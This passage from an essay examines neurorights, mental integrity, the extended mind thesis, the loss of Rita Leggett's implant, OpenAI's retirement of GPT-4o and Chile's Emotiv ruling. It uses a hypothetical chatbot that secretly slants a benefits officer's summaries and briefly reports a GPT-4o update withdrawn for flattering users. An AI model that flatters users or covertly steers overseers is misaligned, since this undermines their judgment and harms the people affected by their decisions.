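The campaigners now claim less than they once did. The Initiative used to say on its website that it worked to incorporate the five rights "or equivalent protections" into human rights documents worldwide. The Neurorights Foundation, which promotes an updated version of the list, now states that neurorights "are not new human rights" and that they rest on existing treaties or further interpretation of them. *Neurorights* (2026), a comparison of legal reforms in the global south, likewise notes that some scholars regard neurorights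 as reconceptualised human rights.

The campaign continues, but the claim that the rights are new has faded. The Foundation still promotes its five principles and lists a law protecting users of neurotechnology among its achievements. It has also replaced "free will" with "agency". The new wording does not mention neurotechnology, so it could cover chatbots, but its phrase "free will to choose their own actions" is no more precise than the original.

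Ligthart shows how an existing right might protect the mind. The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and the European Court of Human Rights has held that this includes mental integrity. The court has applied the protection to threats, bullying and defamation, all of which affect people through words or behaviour. Limiting the right to interference that involves direct access to the brain would therefore narrow a right people already have. Ligthart also rejects the condition that interference must cause harm, partly because it might permit someone to make a person happier by secretly stimulating her brain.

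He prefers a minimal version of the right, which forbids significant interference with someone's mind without their consent. Some influences on the mind are trivial, just as waving a hand near someone's arm may stir the hairs on it without violating her bodily integrity. But the threshold might not be high. Taking a cheek swab without consent infringes bodily integrity even though it is quick and usually painless, and Ligthart asks whether the law should treat the mind the same way.

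Critics worry that a low threshold would turn every advertisement and quarrel into a human rights case. Ligthart answers that human rights mainly bind states, that people consent to much of the influence around them, and that a state may interfere with a right if the interference has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. German constitutional law protects even feeding pigeons in a park, but the authorities can still restrict it for a good enough reason.

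The officer's legal options would therefore depend heavily on who slanted the chatbot. If the benefits agency, a public body, had secretly told it to favour official recommendations, she could at least argue that the state had interfered with her mind, and the agency would have to justify the secrecy. If the provider had given the same instruction, she would usually have no human rights claim against it. She would have to rely on ordinary legislation or argue that the state had failed to protect her.

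### Freedom of thought

Others would rely on freedom of thought. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights guarantees it, as does a binding UN treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Sententia saw cognitive liberty as an update of this right. Ienca reports that the UN Human Rights Committee reads freedom of thought as covering thoughts "on all matters". The Committee permits no limits on the freedom to hold a thought or belief, although states may sometimes restrict how people act on one.

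Freedom of thought can also be violated without a brain device. Ligthart notes that the standard violations include indoctrination and re-education camps, which work mainly through what people see and hear. He also quotes a UN special rapporteur who found growing support among legal scholars for the view that the right includes freedom from manipulation.

The difficulty with freedom of thought is that it is protected absolutely. Suppose the agency wanted to prevent wrongful decisions and secretly told the chatbot to put evidence in the claimant's favour first. A court applying the right to private life could weigh the benefit to claimants against the secrecy. But if the instruction violated freedom of thought, the court would have to forbid it, however many sick people it had helped.

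The same logic could threaten any chatbot, since even the neutral one in Fisher and colleagues' experiment influenced people's views. Courts could avoid this by applying the right only to severe interference, such as coercion or indoctrination, but the right would then not cover a polite, well-argued summary. A right that allows no exceptions can cover only influences that are always wrong, and most steering of an overseer is not clearly wrong in every case.

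### A standard for the process of thinking

In *Why we turn to AI systems* (2026), the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) instead proposes "cognitive integrity" as a standard for governing chatbots and social media, and bases it on existing rights. A person has cognitive integrity if she can direct her own attention, critical thinking and decisions, and act on her own goals rather than those of an outside system.

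CFG allows for the influence that other people and technologies will always have on how we think. Its test is whether a person could, in principle, notice an influence, evaluate it against her own goals and contest it. A system also must not exploit its knowledge of people's mental weaknesses, or its power over them, to get around their deliberation.

The hidden instruction in the officer's chatbot fails this test. She cannot notice it, so she can hardly contest it. She could evaluate the summary by reading the whole file, but that would not reveal why the chatbot had played down the letter. Under this test, she would not need to show that the provider had touched her neural signals, upset her or told her anything false. That makes it clearly better than the bypassing test, which is hard to apply to a summary whose facts are accurate but misleadingly selected.

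The standard also covers harm without steering. CFG warns of displacement, where an AI meets a person's need while she uses the underlying mental abilities less. An honest and accurate chatbot could do this to the officer by reading every file for her. None of the four rights proposed in 2017 covers this, because nobody has interfered with her against her will.

CFG would also change what regulators have to prove. Rules that apply only after a diagnosis of addiction or depression come late, and companies can always point to other possible causes. Under CFG, regulators would instead have to show that a particular feature of a product acts on a known pathway to harm. Experiments can test this for a chatbot, as the book study did for hidden instructions.

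The legal basis is less developed. CFG derives the standard from several rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including dignity, mental integrity and freedom of thought. It acknowledges that these rights do not directly bind private companies the way ordinary regulation does, and that courts have not yet turned them into enforceable standards for AI. Legislators would have to write the detailed rules.

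Those rules would need to do more than let people notice an influence, because people may still follow a promotion that is labeled. The emphasis on a person's own goals is also a poor fit for oversight. If the officer's goal is to clear forty claims before she goes home, a chatbot that helps her approve them unread may serve that goal well. The claimant needs her to pursue the goals of her job, and a standard for protecting her mind cannot guarantee that she will.

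## The loss of Rita Leggett's implant and the retirement of GPT-4o

The proposed rights mostly protect people from technology that interferes with their minds. But people may also come to think with a technology and want to keep it, and then the company that takes it away may be the one interfering. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, lost her brain implant in 2013 when its maker ran out of money. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after protests made it reverse an earlier removal.

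### An implant that warned of seizures

In November 2010, when Leggett was 49, a surgeon in Melbourne laid a strip with sixteen electrodes on the surface of her brain. *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, a 2021 *New Yorker* article, recounts that she was one of fifteen patients in the first human trial of a device from the Seattle company NeuroVista. A unit in her chest sent recordings of her brain activity to a receiver she carried. Once the system had recorded about half a dozen of her typical seizures, the researchers could tune its software to the signals that came before them. A red light then warned her about fifteen minutes before a seizure.

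The implant gave Leggett information without stimulating her brain, and she decided what to do. In that respect it resembled a chatbot more than it resembled the implants that treat Parkinson's disease. When the light came on, she took a drug that prevented the seizure. According to the Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* (2023), she had averaged three seizures a month before the operation and had none during the two-year trial.

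Leggett came to regard the device as part of herself. "We became one," she told the *New Yorker*. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the trial's patients, including one whose words closely match Leggett's. This patient said that with the device she had found herself, and could now bake, bathe safely and make decisions without worrying about what might happen.

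Not everyone felt this way. Three of the others said the device gave them more confidence, but one added that it had not changed him or her as a person. A fourth ignored the warnings. The last became depressed because the receiver was always beeping and showing red, which made her feel she had no control over what she was going to do.

NeuroVista had spent $70 million when it failed to find more investors. The implant's battery lasted three years, and nobody would be available to replace it or to deal with a broken lead or an infection. Leggett, the last participant to give up her implant, tried to buy it, and her husband was willing to take out a second mortgage to pay for it.

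In the *New Yorker*, Leggett is grateful to the staff, who let her keep the implant as long as they could. A later paper on her case describes a company that dismissed her objections. Both accounts may be right, since sympathetic doctors could delay the removal but could not pay to support the device for years.

Leggett's seizures returned after she lost the implant. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023), which draws on interviews with her over six years, reports that losing the abilities she had gained with the implant caused lasting harm. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook knew of no earlier report of such a case. The evidence comes from one person, and the effects of losing the device are hard to separate from those of a serious illness returning.

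The researchers argued that the removal violated the right to mental integrity in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Ienca, who helped propose the four neurorights in 2017, compared it to removing an organ without consent and said that only medical necessity could justify it. The Charter does not govern an American company's trial in Australia, so the argument works better as one about what the law should be. It also rests on the philosophical claim that the implant had become part of Leggett.

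### A notebook as part of a mind

The extended mind thesis holds that things outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in 1998 with a thought experiment, which *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) retells. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has dementia and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook and goes there too.

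Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto's notebook does for him what the memory stored in Inga's brain does for her. Under their "parity principle", we should count something outside the head as part of a mental process if we would count it as such inside the head. They conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind.

Most notebooks would not qualify. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink explain in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024) that Otto's is special because he relies on it constantly, can consult it easily, and automatically believes what he reads there, without the scrutiny he might give a dubious news source.

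Many philosophers prefer a more modest view called embedded cognition, which holds that tools can greatly affect a person's thinking without being parts of her mind. The choice between the two views matters morally. Someone who burns Otto's notebook has injured him if it is part of his mind, but has only destroyed his property and caused him a lot of trouble if it is a tool.

Critics also worry about "cognitive bloat", the concern that if a notebook can be part of a mind, perhaps half the internet can be too. The philosopher Orestis Palermos answers with a stricter test, which requires the person and the object to influence each other continuously while they carry out a task. A camera someone uses for one picture fails this test, but a phone might pass.

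Leggett's implant comes close to meeting either test. It was with her day and night, and she acted on its warnings without checking them. She also changed her behaviour in response to the device, which kept reading her brain.

### Rights for an extended mind

Tesink and colleagues argue that the extended mind thesis would greatly widen the right to mental integrity if it were true, though they do not argue that it is. Suppose someone tears the museum's address out of Otto's notebook just after he says he wants to go there. If the thesis is true, this changes the physical basis of one of his memories, just as giving Inga a chemical that disrupted her recall would change the physical basis of one of hers. So if giving Inga the chemical would infringe a right to mental integrity, tearing out the address does too.

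On the ordinary view, removing Leggett's implant could infringe her right because it caused her anguish. If the implant was part of her mind, as the extended view holds, removing it would infringe her right even if she had felt no anguish.

Ienca and Andorno's test requires direct manipulation of neural signals, and the benefits officer's chatbot only shows her text. The thesis could remove that one obstacle. If the chatbot were part of her mind, a provider that rewrote its hidden instructions would be altering her mind directly.

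But a right against tampering protects whatever is already there. If the chatbot had favoured official recommendations since she started using it, the provider could keep misleading her without altering anything, while removing the slant would alter part of her mind.

Cassinadri avoids this result by ranking what the right protects. The person's own brain and body come first, then devices that extend her mind, and then tools that merely help her think. A device matters morally only because of the person who uses it, so manipulating her weakens the case for protecting it. On this account, the provider could remove the slant.

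He also protects fewer devices than Tesink and colleagues do, because he requires that a device extend the person's self. She must feel that it is part of her and be able to judge how well it serves her aims. Leggett's implant qualifies, but the implant of the patient who felt out of control does not, although it sat just as close to her brain.

Cassinadri then sorts the effects of Leggett's loss by right:

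| Effect of the removal | Right it violated, on Cassinadri's account |
|---|---|
| She lost control over mental abilities that the device supported | Cognitive liberty |
| Her seizures and distress returned, and she lost abilities such as planning | Mental integrity |
| It disrupted her sense of who she was | Psychological continuity |
| Nobody gained unwanted access to her brain data | None (mental privacy was intact) |

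The last row also matters for chatbots because it shows that a company can seriously harm someone's thinking without misusing data about her. The 2025 review *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* found no study that discussed data law in connection with implant removal.

Palermos takes the thesis further, claiming that deliberately damaging an extension of someone's mind "constitutes assault" (quoted in Capriati, 2026, *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law*). Capriati doubts that the law should treat tampering with a phone as it treats manipulating a mind through torture. He thinks people rightly value their thoughts differently from stored data, because words and pictures never fully capture thoughts.

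A defender of the thesis could reply that this intuition is the very thing in dispute. But some consequences of the thesis are hard to accept. Tesink and colleagues note that imprisonment could infringe a prisoner's mental integrity just by separating him from his phone. A state might be able to justify that infringement, but a right that applies so widely would need many exceptions.

It would also be hard to know whom the right protects. Palermos proposes that a person should have sole access to the contents of her extended mind. Clowes and colleagues object that a company would first have to find out which users had made its service part of their minds, and could do so only by monitoring them. The officer's provider would therefore have to study how she thinks in order to respect this right, though it can slant her chatbot without knowing anything about her.

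In *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis*, Buller (2025) questions how much the extended mind thesis adds to concerns about mental integrity. He argues that conscious processes matter most to mental integrity, and that the leading version of the thesis extends only unconscious ones. Otto's notebook holds an address, for example, but Otto himself consciously decides to visit the museum. The extra threat to mental integrity may therefore be modest.

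On this view, a chatbot could extend the officer's memory of a file but not her weighing of the evidence. Buller's argument works well for a chatbot that only looks things up, but it is less reassuring when the chatbot supplies the verdict, because an officer who pastes it in may never consciously weigh the evidence.

### Whether the officer's chatbot qualifies

A chatbot easily meets the condition of accessibility, and it meets the condition of constant availability as long as the provider keeps it running. Otto's notebook has an advantage over a chatbot because nobody can update the notebook overnight.

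It is less clear whether chatbot use meets the condition of trust. When Shaw and Nave's participants consulted a chatbot, they usually followed even its wrong answers, which is far from careful scrutiny but short of automatic belief.

The chatbot meets Clark and Chalmers's trust condition only if the officer accepts its summaries automatically, so it fails when she checks them against the files. If she does accept every summary without question, the chatbot may become part of her mind, but she is no longer overseeing it. A right that depends on automatic trust would therefore protect her reliance on the chatbot best once she had stopped judging it independently.

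The thesis could also make her easier to blame. Clowes and colleagues imagine a recruiter, Janet, who relies on an AI system so heavily that it counts as part of her mind, and the system turns out to discriminate against some candidates. The developer seems responsible if the system is merely a tool, but if it is part of Janet's mind, the biased decisions are her own and she seems responsible for them. If the man who lost his benefits complained, the provider might use this theory to deflect blame.

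Other versions of the thesis do not require blind trust. Palermos's test requires continuous interaction, so an officer who argued with her chatbot all day might pass it. Cassinadri's account requires that she be able to judge how well the device serves her, which is close to what an overseer should do. People also doubt their own memories without concluding that the memories are someone else's.

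Even so, calling the chatbot part of her mind would not remove any blind spots it shared with the system she oversees.

### Two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After an outcry from paying customers, it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that these subscribers had said they needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and that they preferred the way GPT-4o conversed. OpenAI had earlier withdrawn the model's April 2025 update because it flattered users.

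On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February, giving users fifteen days' notice. It retired several other models on the same day. The company cited low demand, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow, likely for good* (2026). It also said that improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made the change workable. OpenAI then retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

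Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, give an estimate of 800,000 people affected by GPT-4o's retirement. That is 0.1% of 800 million, so the estimate may come from multiplying OpenAI's percentage for GPT-4o use by ChatGPT's total number of users. The true number is uncertain because the percentage covers a single day and leaves out people who used GPT-4o only occasionally.

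OpenAI kept GPT-4o available through its API, which programmers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. Some users responded to the loss by making their own versions of the assistant, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*.

According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, companies and educational institutions can turn on selected older models for a limited transition period. A benefits agency with an Enterprise contract could use that time to test a replacement. An officer who had been using ChatGPT through a private account would not have this option.

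### What the two losses have in common

| | Leggett's implant | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Why it ended | The company ran out of money | Low use and newer models, according to OpenAI |
| What the user had left | Treatments that had not controlled her seizures | Other ChatGPT models, and GPT-4o through the API |
| Evidence of harm | The return of her seizures, and interviews over six years | Protests and users' own accounts |
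| Who could have kept it going | Someone willing to fund it | OpenAI |

Leggett's loss must have been far more serious than that of most GPT-4o users. The evidence for her loss is also much stronger. The protests show that people cared about GPT-4o, but not whether they reasoned worse after its retirement.

However, the users' complaints were not necessarily confused. Bye and Kuhlmann point out that these users said they knew what they had been talking to. Many objected that ChatGPT had drawn them into a continuous way of working and then taken it away. A memory feature does not fully solve this, because it stores facts about the user but not the working environment she has built up over many conversations.

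A right to refuse removal would not have been enough for Leggett. *The ethics of explantation* argues that patients have a strong right to keep an implant that performs a function in the body, even if they received it in a trial. *Consent in flux* (2026) proposes that ethics committees check whether the patient depends on the device or identifies with it, then weigh the risk of keeping it against the harm of removing it. But even if both approaches had let Leggett keep her implant, she could still have been left with a failing battery and nobody to service the device.

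Leggett needed someone to have a duty to maintain her implant. In *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) find a gap in the rules about what sponsors owe patients after a trial ends. Regulators could make companies set aside money for maintenance before the first operation. That might have done more for Leggett than a new right over her mind, although it would make some trials too expensive to start.

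OpenAI had more choice than NeuroVista. It was still running GPT-4o for API customers, so it could have kept the model in ChatGPT for longer.

### Would psychological continuity keep a model running?

Leggett has a strong claim under the right to psychological continuity, because she felt that she had become a new person with the implant and lost that person when it was removed.

Few GPT-4o users could say the same. Losing a familiar tone or a convenient routine may be upsetting, but it seldom changes who someone is. A closer case is Cassinadri's example of people with Alzheimer's disease who use devices to record their experiences and so hold on to their life story. Erasing those records would violate their psychological continuity. Someone who had kept a similar record in conversations with GPT-4o could also have a claim, but only to the record. The company could meet it by letting her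 keep or export her conversations, without running the old model.

It is also unclear which version of the model the company would have to keep. OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times under the same name, including an April 2025 update that made it more flattering. If the right forbade any change that users had not agreed to, OpenAI could not have withdrawn that version from users who liked it. If the right allowed OpenAI to replace one version of GPT-4o with another, it is hard to see why it would forbid replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2.

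So the right gives little support to a duty to run a model indefinitely. It better supports more modest duties, such as giving users long notice, keeping the old and new models available together for a period, and letting users take their records with them.

Oversight is a separate reason for these duties. Suppose the officer had compared a sample of GPT-4o's summaries with the full files and learned which kinds of evidence it tended to leave out. She could infer little about the next model from that sample, and fifteen days is not long to test a new one while forty claims are waiting. Her agency could ask the provider for a contract with a longer overlap between models, even if no one's identity was at stake.

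A permanent right to GPT-4o could weaken oversight. If a claims reviewer could no longer judge a claim without that model, keeping it available would hide her loss of judgment. The claimant would be better off with a reviewer who could still assess a file without it.

### Restrictions on chatbots and the freedom to think

Bye and Kuhlmann want users to have more say. Besides retirement, they object to restrictions such as reminders to take a break and systems that pass sensitive messages to a different model. Governments can cause such losses too. They report that after China banned services from engineering emotional dependence in 2026, major platforms removed their companion features entirely and cut millions of users off from what they had built up.

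Bye and Kuhlmann argue that when people work out their ideas in long conversations with a chatbot, it becomes part of the environment in which they think, so restricting it also restricts their thinking. They see this as infringing cognitive liberty, and conclude that anyone who imposes such a restriction on many users at once owes those users an explanation of what the restriction is, why it is justified and how they can contest it.

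The argument does not depend on the extended mind thesis. Bye and Kuhlmann think that even if a chatbot only supports someone's thinking from outside, a company that disrupts this support needs a justification in proportion to what it cuts off.

Bye and Kuhlmann are also concerned about who judges whether a restriction counts as interference. At present the institutions that impose the restriction decide, and they may treat a user's objection as a symptom of unhealthy attachment. This is especially hard on neurodivergent people, some of whom find it easier to think with a chatbot, which does not tire or penalise an unusual way of communicating. Bye and Kuhlmann argue that institutions consider the harm of attachment but not the harm of removing something that helped.

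One objection is that the same right would protect harmful products. People can come to think with a chatbot that flatters them or secretly promotes a sponsor's goods. If users' attachment were enough to block a restriction, the products that created the strongest attachment would be the hardest to withdraw. A company could also invoke its users' cognitive liberty to oppose a ban on hidden promotion.

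Bye and Kuhlmann can answer part of this. They accept that chatbots have harmed people and that companies have a duty of care, and they ask for restrictions to be justified rather than forbidden. OpenAI could quite easily have justified withdrawing the flattering update. Cassinadri's ranking leads to a similar answer, since a device has a weaker claim to protection if it manipulates its user.

Both answers require someone to distinguish a chatbot that helps a person think from one that manipulates her. Bye and Kuhlmann say that there is no settled method for distinguishing extension or useful support from harmful dependence, and that users often have evidence that institutions lack. Users do have such evidence about how well a chatbot suits their way of working, but they are bad at recognizing manipulation. Most people who wrote with a slanted assistant denied that it had influenced them.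 Users' testimony is therefore good evidence of what they would lose under a restriction, but much weaker evidence that the product is safe.

The officer's agency would find it easier to justify a restriction, because her mistakes harm other people. The agency could require her to write down her own view of a claim before she opens the chatbot. This would interfere with how she prefers to think, but the agency could point to the man who lost his income because nobody read page 40.

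A provider that restricts the same chatbot to save money has a weaker reason, and under Bye and Kuhlmann's standard it would have to state that reason and let users challenge it. OpenAI gave a reason for retiring GPT-4o, and the protests of August 2025 won users another six months of access. But they won this as customers, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests it thought it owed them the model.

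## Chile's constitutional amendment and the Emotiv judgment

The people who lost GPT-4o could protest only as customers. In Chile, Guido Girardi, a customer of the American company Emotiv, took a constitutional claim over its brain-recording headset to the Supreme Court in 2023 and won. Girardi is a doctor and former senator who had helped write the constitutional provision on brain activity that the court discussed. Campaigners present the case as proof that neurorights can work in court, so it is a useful case for examining what such rights would do for someone who thinks with a chatbot.

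### From five rights to two sentences

According to the Neurorights Foundation, its founder Rafael Yuste met Girardi in January 2019 to explore an amendment. Girardi and four other senators proposed one in October 2020. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026) recounts that the proposal contained all five rights on Yuste's list, and that the final version was much narrower because legislators struggled to define words such as "mind" and "thoughts". The campaign had given them little help with definitions. Ienca points out that the 2017 *Nature* article that called for neurorights did not address exactly what the rights meant or where their limits lay.

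The Senate approved the shorter text by 39 votes to none, and the Chamber of Deputies approved it in general by 143 to none, with one abstention. Belisario and colleagues find this agreement worrying because it can mean that nobody examined what the text would do. The amendment entered the constitution in October 2021 and made Chile the first country to give brain activity constitutional protection.

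The amendment added two sentences to article 19, number 1, which already protected life and physical and psychological integrity. The first sentence puts scientific and technological development at the service of people and requires it to respect life and physical and psychological integrity. The second leaves the conditions and restrictions for using such technology on people to legislation, which "must especially protect brain activity, as well as the information derived from it".

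The scope of the last phrase, in Spanish *proveniente de* (literally "coming from"), is unclear. The signals that a headset records plainly come from brain activity, but it is harder to say whether a stress score that software calculates from those signals does too. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reads the phrase as covering more than the raw signal, but finds no answer to how much more it covers or which agency would supervise such scores.

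The amendment also does not mention a right to mental privacy or cognitive liberty, and it sets no penalties. A separate bill was meant to supply the detailed rules. When a Senate committee approved the bill, La Tercera's *Neurodatos* reported that it would give neural data the same status as organs, so that nobody could traffic in them. The full Senate later passed the bill, but it stalled in the Chamber of Deputies, and Belisario and colleagues thought it unlikely to be revived. In April 2026, a Chamber committee heard presentations on it and scheduled Yuste as an expert witness. Chile still had no law to carry out the amendment at that point, four and a half years after adopting it.

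### Girardi v. Emotiv

According to the judgment of Chile's Supreme Court (Corte Suprema de Chile, 2023), Girardi bought Emotiv's "Insight" headset through the company's website and received it in March 2022. It is a wireless band with sensors that pick up the brain's electrical activity. To use it, he had to open an account in Emotiv's cloud and accept the terms, then install a program and accept them again. He had chosen the free licence, which did not let him export his own recordings. He recorded his brain activity anyway, and Emotiv stored all the recordings.

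Girardi then brought a protection action, a procedure for people who say that someone is violating or threatening their constitutional rights. He argued that the storage exposed him to hacking, resale of his data and uses he had never agreed to. He also objected that Emotiv kept brain data for research even after users closed their accounts. He invoked the constitutional guarantees of personal integrity, privacy, freedom of conscience and property.

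Emotiv replied that the plaintiff had expressly consented, that the risks he complained of were hypothetical, and that he could have withdrawn his consent at any time but never asked to. It also argued that the research data were anonymous, so they legally counted as statistics and data protection law did not apply.

The Santiago Court of Appeals asked the authorities for their views. The Public Health Institute and the health ministry said the headset needed no authorisation. The customs service said the headset needed a customs certificate, which the service could not find. In May 2023 the court rejected Girardi's claim.

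The Supreme Court reversed that decision on 9 August 2023 and struck out 19 paragraphs of the lower court's reasoning. Its own reasoning relied partly on a Chilean law that requires prior, express, free and informed consent from the subjects of scientific research. The court held that a customer who accepts a device's terms has not given that consent, even tacitly, and that Emotiv could not avoid the requirement by making the data anonymous.

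The rest of the court's reasoning was precautionary. Brain activity used to be entirely private, and only doctors measured it, so the court wanted the authorities to examine a device like this before anyone could sell it. It found that Emotiv had violated two of the four guarantees Girardi invoked, integrity and privacy, by selling the headset without all the necessary authorisations or an assessment by the health authority.

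| What Girardi asked for | What the Supreme Court ordered |
|---|---|
| Deletion of his brain data | Emotiv had to delete everything it had stored from his use of the headset |
| New privacy policies on brain data for users in Chile | No new policies, but the health and customs authorities had to see that Emotiv's handling of data complied with the law |
| A halt to sales in Chile until the policies changed | No halt, but the same authorities had to assess the headset |

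The health review had little effect. In 2024 the Public Health Institute concluded that the headset was not a medical device, because Emotiv sold it for research and personal use rather than for diagnosis or treatment. The headset therefore fell outside the institute's ordinary powers, roughly as the institute had told the lower court. The deletion was the only part of the order that clearly changed anything for Girardi.

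### What people have claimed for the judgment

Yuste told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the ruling was "of extreme historical importance". The Neurorights Foundation lists it as a decision that "upheld neurorights", and *Neural Rights*, a page by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says the amendment guarantees mental privacy. But the word "neurorights" does not appear in the judgment, and the two guarantees that Emotiv violated were already in the constitution before 2021.

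Some Chilean supporters go further. Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo (2026), in *Los neuroderechos ante la perplejidad de los avances científicos y tecnológicos*, write that the case involved violations of all four guarantees. They also attribute several principles to the court, including two that do not appear in the judgment: a rejection of take-it-or-leave-it contracts for neurotechnology and a possible right to compensation.

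The court called the amendment a direct mandate of protection, so it was willing to apply the new text before the legislature had passed detailed rules. It also ordered a foreign company to delete a person's brain recordings, and did not require him to prove that anyone had misused them.

### The critics and their opponents

Belisario and colleagues think the amendment duplicates protections Chile already had. The constitution protected privacy and psychological integrity, and ordinary laws covered sensitive data and informed consent in medicine and research. They argue that a machine that could read thoughts would threaten the right to privacy in a new way but would not create a new right, just as a new weapon does not change the right to life. They also share Bublitz's complaint that expertise in neuroscience is not expertise in regulation.

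The judgment supports their argument. Girardi could have had his data deleted under the ordinary right to erasure of personal data, but the court never decided whether brain data count as personal data. It also did not explain what legal power the health institute had to vet a non-medical product, and the institute's later report suggests that it had none.

The objection about vagueness draws on Pablo López Silva, who warns that lawmakers confuse the mental, the neural and the psychological. Someone might give informed consent to a procedure that changes her brain and then suffer severe psychological damage from it. A law that protects the brain from unauthorised interference would do little for her, because she authorised the interference.

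The most serious warning concerns the medical effects of the pending bill, not the amendment. Belisario and colleagues read the bill as defining neurotechnology so broadly that it could cover electroconvulsive therapy, deep brain stimulation and the monitoring of patients' brains during surgery. The bill would also forbid such technology for patients who cannot consent. That could deny a brain-computer interface to someone who has no other way to communicate, and delay treatment for someone who has just had a stroke. A rule meant to protect minds could therefore harm the patients who most need help, though legislators could presumably write exceptions for these cases.

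The critics are less convincing when they dismiss the lawsuit as theatre on the grounds that Girardi understood the technology and knowingly accepted the terms. Test cases often have well-prepared claimants, and buyers who know much less accept the same terms.

Rubano Lapasta and Lagos Arévalo have a better answer on this point than on the novelty of the rights. They argue that someone who can only accept or reject a company's conditions as a whole consents in a weak sense, and that informed consent requires more. Stanford Law School adds that the amendment gives information from the brain its own constitutional status, even if ordinary law could have produced the deletion. That is true, but the status has not yet produced a result that ordinary law could not. The case for relying on ordinary law is also getting stronger, because a new Chilean data law, due to take effect on 1 December 2026,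 creates a data protection agency that can investigate and fine companies.

### The benefits officer in Santiago

Suppose the benefits officer works in Chile, and the provider has secretly instructed her chatbot to favour official recommendations. Nobody measures her brain activity, so the amendment's most famous words do not obviously apply, but other parts of it might. Its first sentence covers technological development in general, which includes chatbots. Its second requires legislators to protect brain activity "especially", which implies that they should protect other things too.

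She would also have an advantage over an officer in Europe, who usually has no human rights claim against a private company. Girardi directly sued Emotiv, a private company in San Francisco. He did not have to show that he had suffered, so she might not have to show that the chatbot had made her ill.

But the officer would still need to explain how a slanted summary violates psychological integrity, a term the court did not define. The court faulted Emotiv for lacking authorisations and proper consent to use Girardi's recordings for research. If the officer asked the health institute to examine her chatbot, the institute would probably reply that software for summarising benefits files is not a medical device either. The amendment would not add much to her argument, because the constitution already protected psychological integrity before 2021.

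The remedy would also suit her poorly. If a court copied the order against Emotiv, the provider would have to delete her conversations, but the hidden instruction would remain and slant the next summary because it is not data about her.

The court's reasoning on consent might help her if a provider gave some officers one hidden instruction and others a different one, to find out which made them agree with official recommendations more often. That would be an experiment on people, and under the court's reasoning, accepting the terms of service would not count as consent to it. This argument would not require brain recordings. However, the research law was written with biomedical studies in mind, and a court might well treat the experiment as ordinary product testing. The argument would also fail if every officer got the same instruction from the start, because there would be no experiment.

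Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, considers an employer who receives a score labeling a job applicant emotionally unstable. Chile's constitution explicitly addresses the score's source if it came from a headset, but the amendment provides no general rules for a score derived from the applicant's writing, even though the consequences for the applicant are the same. Horiuchi would regulate both scores alike. Even that reform would not cover the officer's case, because the hidden instruction involves no inference about her mind.

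Some Chileans already read the protection of brain activity more broadly. In July 2026 a Chamber committee approved in general three bills to protect children online, one of which would safeguard brain activity in digital settings, CNN Chile's *¿Fin a la adicción a las redes sociales?* (2026) reports. The bills deal with social media and other platforms, not headsets. Similarly, the psychiatrist Elías Arab (2026), in *Neuroprotección*, uses that word to mean protecting the conditions in which a young person develops autonomy and critical judgment.

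This reading could cover a chatbot, but it would also cover newspapers and teachers unless legislators added a further test, such as whether the influence was hidden.

Arab also proposes that the state be required to assess any digital technology before providing it to children. A similar duty to assess the tools that public agencies give their staff would help the benefits officer more than the Emotiv order would, since someone might discover the slant before she relied on it. It would not cover a chatbot she had started using on her own initiative.

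### Followers elsewhere

Politicians and scholars in several other countries want to follow Chile. In Mexico, Lagunes Soto Ruíz's *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto por el que se expide la Ley* (2024) proposed a general law on neurorights and neurotechnologies. Blasi Casagran's *Neurotechnology and Human Rights in Europe* cites Chile as a sign that legal change is urgent and feasible, although so far Chile has mainly shown that an amendment can be passed.

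An Argentine bill, *Ley de Protección de la Actividad Cerebral, Privacidad Mental y Neurodatos* (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, 2025), has broader aims than the Chilean amendment, including cognitive liberty and mental identity. But it would regulate only technologies that can record, interpret or alter neural signals, so it would not cover a chatbot. In Brazil, the legal scholar López Valle proposes in *Neurodireitos, agência humana e direito fundamental na Constituição brasileira* (2026) that the constitution recognise neurorights, and counts human agency and algorithmic discrimination among the interests at stake. Those interests could extend to the officer's chatbot, but the proposal is not yet a legal text.

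## Neural-data laws in the United States and UNESCO's recommendation

Chile protects brain activity in its constitution, while some American states have added neural data, which comes from measuring nervous system activity, to their existing privacy laws. Colorado and California did this in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. These laws let customers ask a company to delete such recordings, so someone in Girardi's position would not need to go to a supreme court in those states.

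### Four definitions of neural data

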